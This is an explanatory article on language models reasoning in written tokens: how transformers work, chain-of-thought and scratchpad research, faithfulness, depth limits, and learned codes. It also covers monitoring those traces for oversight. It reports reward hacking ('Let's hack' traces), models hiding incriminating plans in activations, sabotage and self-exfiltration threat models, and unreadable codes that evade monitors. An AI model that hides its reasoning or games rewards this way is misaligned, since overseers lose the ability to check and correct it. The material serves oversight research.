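# Externalised reasoning: reading and editing a model's computation through the symbols it writes

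## What does it mean for a model to reason in written symbols?

Externalised reasoning is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Given a sum, a planning problem or a piece of code to check, the model first writes numbers, labels or sentences, and then the solution. This improves the answer on many tasks. It also interests AI safety researchers because a person can read and change the steps without examining or altering the network itself. Researchers disagree about how much to trust the written steps, and the disagreement centres on how a language model generates text.

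### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, which developers choose before training. An example sentence in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) becomes 36 tokens when split into characters and 7 when split into words. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a very large vocabulary that still can't represent new words. Developers therefore use common whole words and fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and add single characters so that every word can be represented. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 3 27B has one of about 262,000 (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*).

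Nearly all frontier systems share one design, the Transformer. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the input. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, and Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

Each layer has one part that transforms every position separately and another, attention, that moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j and gives j the weight

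w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(u)/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions u on which i may draw. The update is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Serret likens this to a database. A database returns the value whose key matches the query exactly, whereas attention returns a blend in which closer matches count for more. In models that generate text, a mask limits each position to itself and the positions before it.

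After the last layer, the network turns the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A separate routine, called sampling, then picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

Because of the mask, a new token never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so software caches them and computes only what the newest token needs. According to Serret, the cache reduces the computation for attention over a whole text from the cube of its length to the square, but uses a good deal of memory.

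### The loop

One forward pass yields one token, so a model needs a loop to write anything longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write S(0) for the user's input and M for the model, sampling included. Each cycle then follows the rule

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where ⊕ means "followed by". The model takes the whole sequence so far, produces a token, and the token joins the sequence that serves as the next input.

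Suppose the input asks for (20 + 10) × 3, and suppose for simplicity that every number and sign is one token. Four of the cycles look like this:

| Cycle k | Written so far | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | 20 |
| 4 | 20 + 10 = | 30 |
| 6 | 20 + 10 = 30 , | 30 |
| 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 , 30 × 3 = | 90 |

The pass at cycle 4 does the addition. The pass at cycle 10 only has to multiply, because the 30 from the earlier pass is now part of its input. A current model could produce 90 here without writing anything down, but the same procedure also works for problems far too long for a single pass.

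### The whiteboard

Levy and colleagues explain the loop with an analogy. A person stands in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on first entering the room. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person can still solve long problems by leaving partial results on the board for the next interval. The person stands for the model, the words for its tokens, and the ten seconds for the limited computation in one forward pass, which the model cannot extend for a harder word.

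Someone reading the board can make two mistakes. The first is to assume that it shows all the work. The paper's example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number depends on all those before it. To get from 14 to 42, the solver must add 1×14, 1×5, 2×2, 5×1 and 14×1, but writes none of this arithmetic on the board. A solver might also work out two numbers in each interval and write only the second.

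The onlooker may also misunderstand what the words mean. A solver who adds 10 to every number before writing it, and subtracts 10 when reading it back, would leave 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 on the board and still report 42. These examples show that such a gap is possible, but not how often real models have one. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on vast amounts of ordinary language may incline a model to use words in their ordinary sense. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say they believe current models do so by default.

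The analogy needs one correction, which Levy and colleagues give in a plain-language version of their paper. A Transformer works as if the person, before each interval, went through the board from the first word and reconstructed the thinking behind every word. The cache stores that reconstruction. It adds no information beyond what the tokens determine, since anyone with the same model and tokens could compute it again. But it holds far more than a reader can see in the tokens, and later passes use it through attention. A partial result can therefore be held in the activations above an earlier word and influence the answer without ever being written down, though the number of layers limits this.

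### Where the idea came from

Hobbyists had language models reason in writing before researchers did. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a bibliography on the website of the writer Gwern, lists posts from 2020 in which users of the forum 4chan had GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, work through arithmetic in the voice of a fictional character. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen (2026) compares the technique to using scratch paper, because once the model has written down the first step, it can use it for the second.

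Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, turned this into a training method and called the written steps a scratchpad. Their examples for adding 29 and 57 spelled out the schoolbook procedure, with each carry written after the label "C:": 9 and 7 make 6, carry 1; then 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, carry 0. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed the longer sums completely, while larger models did steadily better with one. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% after training, and from 8.8% to 20.1% when the model saw only four examples in its input. But when trained on only 374 human-written programming tasks, a model that wrote out each step of a program's execution predicted the result correctly 5% of the time, against 10% for one that answered directly.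 More training data later improved the step-by-step version.

Training turned out to be unnecessary for large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked solutions in the input, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. One of their problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its input gave only answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a benchmark of school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models, but it didn't help small ones.

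Two control experiments in the same paper tested why chain-of-thought prompting worked. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, to test whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer, to test whether the prompt merely helped it recall relevant knowledge. Accuracy stayed near the level of plain prompting in both, so neither explanation was enough. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

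In an August 2022 post titled *Externalized reasoning oversight*, Tamera Lanham proposed making a model think out loud and supervising its reasoning as well as its result, so that an overseer could catch a plan to deceive or gain power before the model acted on it. The scheme needed tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, models that would pass those tests, and tools to check the reasoning for steps that people would reject. Lanham pointed out that people can edit the reasoning as well as read it, which lets them test whether a step matters. She also warned that training a model to produce approved reasoning might teach it to hide the rest. Critics replied that a plan could cause great harm as a side effect even if none of its steps mentioned harm, and Lanham accepted that her proposal did not cover this case.

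Developers have since made written reasoning part of training. Korbak and colleagues describe reasoning models as trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before they answer or act. In the basic form of this training, the reward depends on the final result, so the trace changes only in ways that help the model reach that result.

### Discrete, named, read, intervene

Written symbols are *discrete*. Each token is one item from a finite list, with nothing halfway between "30" and "31", so it carries much less information than a vector can. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates about 15 bits for a token and about 40,960 for a vector of 2,560 numbers, some 2,700 times as many. The larger figure is the vector's storage size, so it is an upper limit on the information the vector holds. Still, some information is lost at every step. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains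 that the final vector may represent several plausible next moves, or doubt about which is right, and that writing a token keeps only one of them. The cache keeps activations from lower layers but not the final vector. Restricting the model to tokens can also help. Nye and colleagues expected that forcing each intermediate state into definite tokens would stop small errors from building up from one step to the next.

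A symbol is *named* when a person can state in advance what it stands for. The digit after "C:" in the addition scratchpad is a named symbol, because the format's designers chose it to represent the carry. The 24 in the disguised Catalan sequence looks just as clear, but it stands for 14 and misleads anyone who doesn't know the code. A name is therefore only a hypothesis about how the model uses a symbol.

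*Reading* a trace means recovering the intermediate items using only its symbols, not the network's weights or activations. Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens, which the model processes, from reasoning text, which is what an English speaker understands those tokens to mean. Reading succeeds to the extent that this understanding matches how the model uses the tokens.

To *intervene* is to change a symbol and let the loop continue. Someone could stop the example above after cycle 4, replace 30 with 40, and let the model carry on. If the model relies on what it wrote, it should go on to 40 × 3 = 120. If it still ends at 90, it used a bypass, a route from the input to the answer that does not pass through the written sum. The edit needs no special tools, because the altered sequence is an ordinary input. Patching, by contrast, replaces activations and so requires access to the network's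 internals.

### Faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it agrees with the computation behind it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge consults a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with the program's explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

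They argue that people therefore cannot measure faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains of thought that ended in correct answers and found 48 logically and mathematically sound. This is evidence that the written steps were valid, but the model may not have used them to reach its answers.

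Jacovi and Goldberg also reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it differs from the model's actual process. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, which may vary across models, tasks and inputs. They were writing about explanations in general, including ones that a separate component writes after the decision. A trace comes before the answer and feeds into it, so it has a better claim to faithfulness than an explanation written afterwards, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing any method with such a claim in the same way as the others.

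Any given trace raises three questions. Can a person read the symbols and recover the items that the model goes on to use? If a person edits a step, does the model give the answer that the edited step implies? Do the symbols reflect the computation that produced the answer, or did the part that determined the answer happen somewhere else?

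## Why would written symbols show what a model is computing?

The case for reading a trace as a record of the model's computation rests on four premises:

1. A hard problem forces the model to write down intermediate results.
2. Later steps use what the model wrote.
3. The symbols mean to the model what they mean to a reader.
4. The model leaves out little that matters.

The claim about hard problems follows from how a Transformer's layers connect, so researchers have been able to prove versions of it. The claims about meaning and completeness depend on how developers train a model and have weaker support.

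### Results only move up

Let h(i, ℓ) be the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and let h(i, 0) be the vector that the network looks up for the token itself. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define each new vector as a function of vectors from the layer below:

h(i, ℓ) = f( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1) )

Attention can read a result from any earlier position, but each time the network uses a result, the output is one layer higher. Suppose a partial sum first appears after layer 40, at some word in the input. Layer 41 can read it at that position and every later one, but layers 1 to 40 can't read it at any position, however long the text grows. The cache doesn't change this, since it only stores keys and values computed under the same rule.

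A result at the top layer can return to the bottom only through a token. The model emits the token, and the next pass looks up its vector and feeds it to the first layer. In a model with L layers, a computation can therefore run through at most L layers before it has to pass through a token. If the model writes T tokens, the longest possible chain is about L × T layers. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, a trace of 1,000 tokens raises the limit from 62 to about 62,000. The model reaches that limit only if each pass builds on the token before it.

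Layers are a rough unit because each one bundles many operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count elementary operations instead. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds of pairwise addition, and adding n takes about log₂ n. Their "opaque serial depth" is the longest chain of such operations between two points that people can read. For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length, the depth is at most 11,662. For the smallest model in the family, the limit is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T now stands for the length of the whole text, so doubling the text adds only 8 operations to the limit. A longer prompt therefore gives a model much more to work on in parallel but hardly any more steps in sequence.

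*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different counting rules and finds that no open-weight model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly added serial computation by letting models write more. The depths of closed models are not public, but the paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have depths within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed vectors back to lower layers, or run the same layers repeatedly, can go much deeper between tokens.

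In all these figures, a token counts as a point where a reader can inspect the computation, which assumes that the reader can understand the token. This assumption matters a great deal for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't.

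### How little a token carries

A model can return information to its first layer only through the tokens it writes, and a token carries much less than a vector. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers nominally holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites a similar comparison from the scenario forecast *AI 2027* as one reason to expect developers to adopt "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning in vectors that the model feeds back to itself.

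The narrow channel partly helps a reader, because a model can return a lot of information to its first layer only by spreading it over many tokens. Even 1,000 tokens carry at most 16,600 bits, about a quarter of one vector. The limit doesn't apply to information that later passes read from the cache, but that information stays at its own layer, so it can't restart a computation from the first layer.

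### What Transformers can compute with and without written steps

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the claim about hard problems precise. Researchers fix the number of layers, let the input length n grow without limit, and ask which problems some Transformer could solve. Merrill and Sabharwal answer this for different numbers of written steps, though the first row of the table comes from earlier work.

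| Steps written for an input of length n | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | All regular languages, and possibly some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a constant-depth circuit can solve with polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote. L contains the problems that a computer can solve using only memory proportional to log n. A regular language is any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass over the input. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of tractable. The results for n steps and for polynomially many steps rest on a construction in which each written token simulates one step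 of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The construction assumes small changes to the usual Transformer design.

Following five cups through a long series of shuffles and reporting their final order is a good example of a serial problem. The problem is a regular language, so a model can solve it for n shuffles by writing about n steps. Most theorists believe it lies outside TC⁰, in which case no Transformer of fixed depth can solve it for every length without writing intermediate steps.

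*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without written steps, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks the majority gates, so they can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With T written steps, they can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates. In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token. To compute the next gate, attention fetches the two values it needs, and the rest of the network combines them. Writing the result back into the input "resets the 'depth'" of that result to zero, in the paper's words.

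Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the five-cup problem. Models that wrote the order after each shuffle learned the task. In a control condition, the models had to predict the same intermediate orders during training but couldn't write them and read them back. Their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. So the extra information in training didn't explain the gain.

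As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, these theorems are asymptotic. They show that a fixed network must eventually fail as the input grows, but not at what length a particular model fails. The results for more precise arithmetic also depend on unproved conjectures, chiefly that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. And even if a theorem shows that some Transformer could solve a problem by writing out steps, training may not produce that Transformer.

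He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, address that last gap with a result that covers every Transformer, regardless of training. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach. A model that runs for a fixed number of passes is such a circuit. So replacing the trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler, lowers the accuracy of a model above the ceiling by at least the amount by which it had exceeded it.

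Their main test is a version of the cup problem with 60 possible orders, where the ceiling is the one-in-60 chance of guessing right. Small Transformers that wrote the running order made no errors on up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the trace, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance. Models that wrote nothing could follow about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These limits are for one task, but they show that a layer can do more than a reader might expect, since eight layers did work for which the written method uses 110 tokens. On mathematics benchmarks, where nobody knows the ceiling, erasing the trace lowered the scores of open models with up to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points.

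These proofs show that a successful model puts something necessary into its tokens, but they don't require the trace to be readable.

### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues build their case for monitoring on this result. Their July 2025 position paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, gives two reasons why a monitor (an automated system that reads traces and flags suspicious ones) might work. Models can't succeed at some tasks without writing out their reasoning (necessity), and they often write it out even when they could manage without it (propensity).

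How reliable a monitor can be depends on whether a model has to write out its reasoning or only tends to. A model that has to write a plan in order to carry it out can't simply stop writing, whereas a tendency could disappear if training changed or the model learned that someone was reading. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their traces, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this openness comes from necessity. Most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and don't distinguish necessity from tendency.

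The paper connects the need for written reasoning to safety by arguing that the most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning. It defines the "externalized reasoning property" as the claim that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default. The claim about memory is based on the architecture, while the claim about understanding is an observation about current models.

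Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might write the harmless part of a plan and keep the incriminating part in its activations. They add that some harmful acts need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. As models learn to do more within a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. The researchers therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They call the opportunity to monitor written reasoning "fragile" because more reinforcement learning, direct training on the trace or a new architecture could each remove it.

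### Whether later steps use the trace

When a task fits into a single pass, a model can write steps and then ignore them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward only for the final answer. To measure how much a trace mattered, they cut it off after each token k, forced an answer and recorded the probability p(k) of the answer that the model had originally given. Their score is

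(1/T) Σ JS( p(k), p(T) )

where T is the length of the trace and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score of zero means that the model was as sure of its answer before writing as afterwards.

Training lowered the score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the final score was below 0.1 on 18. Where the traces ended up unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much as one trained to reason. The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. These results fit the ceiling theorem, since a model needs its trace only for what it can't do in one pass. The model was small and many of the puzzles were easy, so the proportions may not carry over to frontier systems, but the results show that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make a model depend on what it writes.

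### Skipped values and private codes

Even if a model has to write and uses what it writes, its trace can mislead. Levy and colleagues describe two ways this can happen when a process writes out the Catalan numbers. In one, the process computes two values in each cycle and writes only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. In its last cycle, it reads 1 and 5, recomputes the missing 1 and 2, computes 14 and then 42, and writes only 42. Each written number means what it appears to mean, but the trace is incomplete because a reader can't see the 14 that the process needed to reach 42.

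The process that adds 10 to every value has the opposite fault. It writes down every value in the sequence, but misleads anyone who takes the numbers literally. Changing a symbol would not necessarily reveal the code. If someone replaces the 15 in the sequence 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 with 16, the process reads a 6, writes 26 and 58, and reports 48 instead of 42. The changed answer shows that the process used the symbol, but not whether it read the symbol as 16 or as 6.

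Both processes satisfy the first two premises, because they can't finish without using what they have written. So proving that a model must write, and must use what it writes, can't show that a reader will understand the result.

Even the plain sequence shows only values. A model could get 42 by adding up products of the earlier values, or by a shortcut that needs only the latest number, multiplying 14 by 18 and dividing by 6, and the written sequence would be the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also distinguish reading intermediate values from knowing the method that produced them. They add that language models learn from people who write out their methods, so a trace in ordinary language often describes the method as well.

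Accuracy stayed at chance when He and colleagues trained small Transformers on the cup problem to write only every second order, or fewer. The networks were probably deep enough, since those with four layers could follow about 30 shuffles in one pass. This suggests that a model may fail to learn to skip steps even when its architecture allows it, though the evidence comes from small networks on one artificial task.

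### What training on human text does, and where it stops

A model's architecture would allow it to reason in a private code, but researchers usually argue that training makes this unlikely. Before it learns to reason at length, a model spends most of its training predicting text that people wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this pushes it to treat words as people do, because that helps it predict the next word. Levy and colleagues also hypothesise, but don't test, that training gives a model little reason to learn a code, since it would have to encode and decode as well as solve the problem.

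The reply is weaker when later training rewards only the answer, because a trace written in code then gets the same reward as a plain one if the answer is right. Korbak and colleagues point out that until reasoning models arrived, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged. They cite earlier experiments in which rewarding only outcomes made language models drift away from legible English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than the original training on text has, but warn that far more reasoning training could reverse this.

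Yu and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They removed the answer from each trace and gave the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the trace as sufficient. After training, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. In geometry problems, the trained model tended to write out slopes, equations and the point where the lines met. In matrix puzzles, however, it became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans, which shows that training can improve answers while making traces less informative. The experiment is better evidence about what models leave out than about whether they give words private meanings, because a vague trace isn't a code.

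Measures of depth can't detect this kind of decline. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that developers could calculate before training a model, so they count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text and still uses them as text, even when reinforcement learning has turned the trace into gibberish.

### Which premises are proved

Because of the layer structure of a standard Transformer, a long enough serial computation must pass through tokens. Li and colleagues prove, without relying on unproven conjectures, that writing lets a model with fixed precision solve more problems. Experiments are needed to find the point at which a given model has to start writing. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a model relies on the content of its trace whenever it exceeds a task's ceiling, but the ceiling is unknown for most practical tasks, and below it a model may ignore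 what it wrote. No theorem covers the other two premises, that symbols keep their ordinary meanings and that the unwritten part of the computation is unimportant. Both have to be tested on each model, and further training can change whether they hold.

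## What kinds of symbols can a model emit, and who can read them?

Ordinary words already have meanings, which a model can keep when it writes them. Developers can also add tokens to the model's vocabulary that have no meaning until training gives them a use. Several kinds of symbol fall between these two, and they differ in how much of their meaning people decide in advance.

| Kind of symbol | Example | Where the meaning comes from | What a reader can check |
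|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "300 − 50 = 250" | Ordinary usage, which the model learned from human writing | Whether each step is true and follows from earlier ones |
| Symbolic shorthand | "C: 1" for a carry of 1 | A key, or worked examples that imply one | The same, after expanding the shorthand |
| Fields of a fixed form | "cost: 7" | The designer of the format | Every value, often with a program |
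| Tokens for plans or operations | A new token for "multiply" | A developer's labels or definitions | Whether the next step fits the label |
| Learned codes | "Code 278" | Training | Only the number, order and frequency of the codes, unless someone builds a decoder |

### From sentences to fields

With free text, a reader can often find the exact step where a trace goes wrong. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's attempt at a problem about Mark, who has $50, earns $10 a day and wants a $300 bike. The model calculates that 50 − 300 = −250. It then adds 300 to 50 to make the amount positive, gets 350, and answers 35 days. The right answer is 25, and a reader who can do the arithmetic can see that the addition is the mistake. The reader needs no key to follow this trace, but has to assume that the model uses words and signs as people do.

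Shorthand replaces sentences with signs that someone explains or demonstrates beforehand, like the "C:" in the addition scratchpad. *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting Elicits Planning in Large Language Models* (2023) uses only the prompt to introduce shorthand for planning problems, and suggests that training on such traces would help further. A reader who knows what the signs mean can check shorthand as easily as text. But the model may have to infer their meanings from only a few examples, and most signs have other uses in ordinary writing.

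A fixed form goes further, because the designer decides what each position in an entry stands for. Su and colleagues trained a model on mazes in which an agent must fetch coloured keys, one at a time, to open doors of the same colour. Each training trace lists squares in the style of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. An entry gives a square's coordinates, the estimated distance left and the number of moves so far. In one example the agent starts at (11, 5) and the goal is at (1, 1). The first entry gives an estimate of 14, which is |11 − 1| + |5 − 1|, and 0 moves. The next square is (11, 4), with an estimate of 13 and 1 move. A short program could check every entry this way. Execution traces of computer programs, and rubrics with one score per criterion, have a similar structure.

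The maze example lists only the squares on the final route, so a reader who checks every entry knows that the route works but learns nothing about the alternatives.

### Giving a new token a meaning on purpose

Developers can also add a token and choose what it should mean. *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (Wang, Caccia and colleagues, 2023) added such tokens to the steps of a trace to gain more control over the reasoning. Performance improved on three base models with very few extra parameters, but the paper left interpreting the tokens to future work. If a developer reserves a planning token for multiplication, a reader can easily check whether a multiplication follows it. A match shows only that the label fits the next step, because the model might have multiplied without the token.

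In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) gave a new token its meaning through definitions. They collected texts that define a concept, replaced every mention of the concept with the token, and trained only the token's embedding, the vector that the network looks up for it. They froze the rest of the model, Llama 3.1 8B, so this one vector had to help the model predict all the definitions. They then placed the token in prompts. The model did not write it in a trace, so the experiment tests whether a new token can acquire a chosen meaning, but not whether a model would reason with it.

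One concept was "hallucinations", fluent answers that are false. The definitions had 20 paragraphs and 102 mentions. The model then answered 1,000 factual questions under prompts that told it to generate the token, told it not to, or left the token out.

| Prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generate" the token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
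| "Do not generate" the token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |

Hallucinations rose and fell as expected from the definition. But forbidding the token mainly led the model to decline more questions, including ones it would have got right, and the answers it did give were no more reliable.

The other concept was "recasting", in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. Of 215 pupils' answers that contained mistakes, the model recast 62% when prompted to apply the token's technique, 23% with no such instruction and 20% when prompted to avoid the technique. With the English word "recasting" in place of the token, it recast only 17%, because it usually corrected the mistake openly. In this case, a vector that no person could read steered the model better than an ordinary word did. With the token, however, the model also recast 41% of the answers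 that contained no mistake.

Definitions worked less well for new facts. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on a long article about an invented tower in Montevideo. The model picked up the general idea of a landmark in that city but made up names, dates and heights.

### Codes without a dictionary

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave up on assigning meanings. They wanted to avoid the cost of long traces, and noted that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, performed well even though its traces mixed languages. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 tokens with names such as A, AE and BB to a model's vocabulary, plus two markers for the start and end of the abstract trace. The new tokens begin with random embeddings, and training proceeds as follows:

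1. The researchers bootstrap the codes from verbal traces. Each training sequence contains a question, a trace in words, a string of codes and the answer. A mask lets the codes draw on the question and the words, but lets the answer draw only on the question and the codes. In the first round the codes are random. In later rounds the model picks them after reading the question and the verbal trace.
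2. The researchers then remove the verbal trace. The model writes codes from the question alone, and they train it on those codes followed by the correct answer. They run this distillation and the bootstrapping before it three times.
3. Reinforcement learning refines the choice of codes. The model makes several attempts at each question, and a second model scores the answers from 0 to 10. Training makes attempts that beat the average of their group more likely, and the rest less likely.

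Whenever the model writes an abstract trace, the software restricts its choice to the set A, which contains the 64 codes and the end marker. If the model gives token a the probability p(a), the restricted probability is

p′(a) = p(a) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all u in A

and every token outside A gets zero. After at most 128 codes the software forces the end marker, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

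The table compares two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, after supervised training and reinforcement learning. One reasons in words and the other in codes. The token counts include the answer.

| Test | Words: score | Words: tokens | Codes: score | Codes: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
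| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the version with codes used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost less than two points. Both parts of the training were necessary. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 82.0, slightly below the original model's 82.4.

These scores don't isolate what the codes contribute, because the answers also contain reasoning. The model can write at most 128 codes, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens on AIME must be ordinary text. Even short answers can include reasoning. When asked for the area and height of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, the model wrote its codes and then, in plain text, named Heron's formula, gave the area as 84 and divided 2 × 84 by 14.

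In one of the paper's examples, a car drives out at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, and the trip takes four hours. The verbal trace contains the equation d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and the solution d = 120 km. The abstract trace is C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F, followed by the same answer. This trace is as discrete as the verbal one, and anyone can copy or edit it, but nobody can say which code, if any, stands for the half-hour rest.

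The model's uneven use of codes is weak evidence that they have meanings. After reinforcement learning, the model used F far more than any other code, and the frequencies of the rest fell off roughly as a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses codes for common concepts. But when they skipped the bootstrapping, the model also came to favour a few codes, though in a less neat pattern, and those codes didn't improve its answers.

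Shuffling the codes is a better test. It lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6 to 82.8, about where the original model started, so the order of the codes matters. Part of the drop may arise because a shuffled string is unlike anything the model saw in training. Scores also improved as the vocabulary grew from one code to 64, which suggests that the choice of code matters as well as the number of extra tokens.

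There is also a reason to doubt that the codes hold everything that the answer draws on. The paper limits the information that can flow from the verbal trace to the answer during bootstrapping:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

Here C is the verbal trace, Y the answer, X the question, Z the codes and H the activations at the codes' positions. I measures the information that two things share, given whatever comes after the bar. Because Z comes after the bar, the formula measures only information that someone who knows every code still lacks. In the first round the codes are random and can't carry anything about the verbal trace, so all the information is of this kind. The training therefore teaches the model to store useful results in the activations at the codes' positions, where a reader can't see them.

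### Codes with a decoder

Other researchers build codes out of readable traces and keep a way to turn them back into text. Their tool is vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook:

q(x) = the entry c(k) with the smallest ‖x − c(k)‖²

Suppose the codebook has three entries: code 1 is (0, 0), code 2 is (1, 0) and code 3 is (0, 1). The squared distances from the vector (0.9, 0.2) to these entries are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45, so it becomes code 2. The vector (0.7, −0.1) also becomes code 2, so the two can no longer be distinguished. In practice, an encoder turns text into vectors, the codebook rounds them, and a decoder tries to recover the text. Training adjusts all three so that the recovered text matches the original, but the numbering of the codes is arbitrary.

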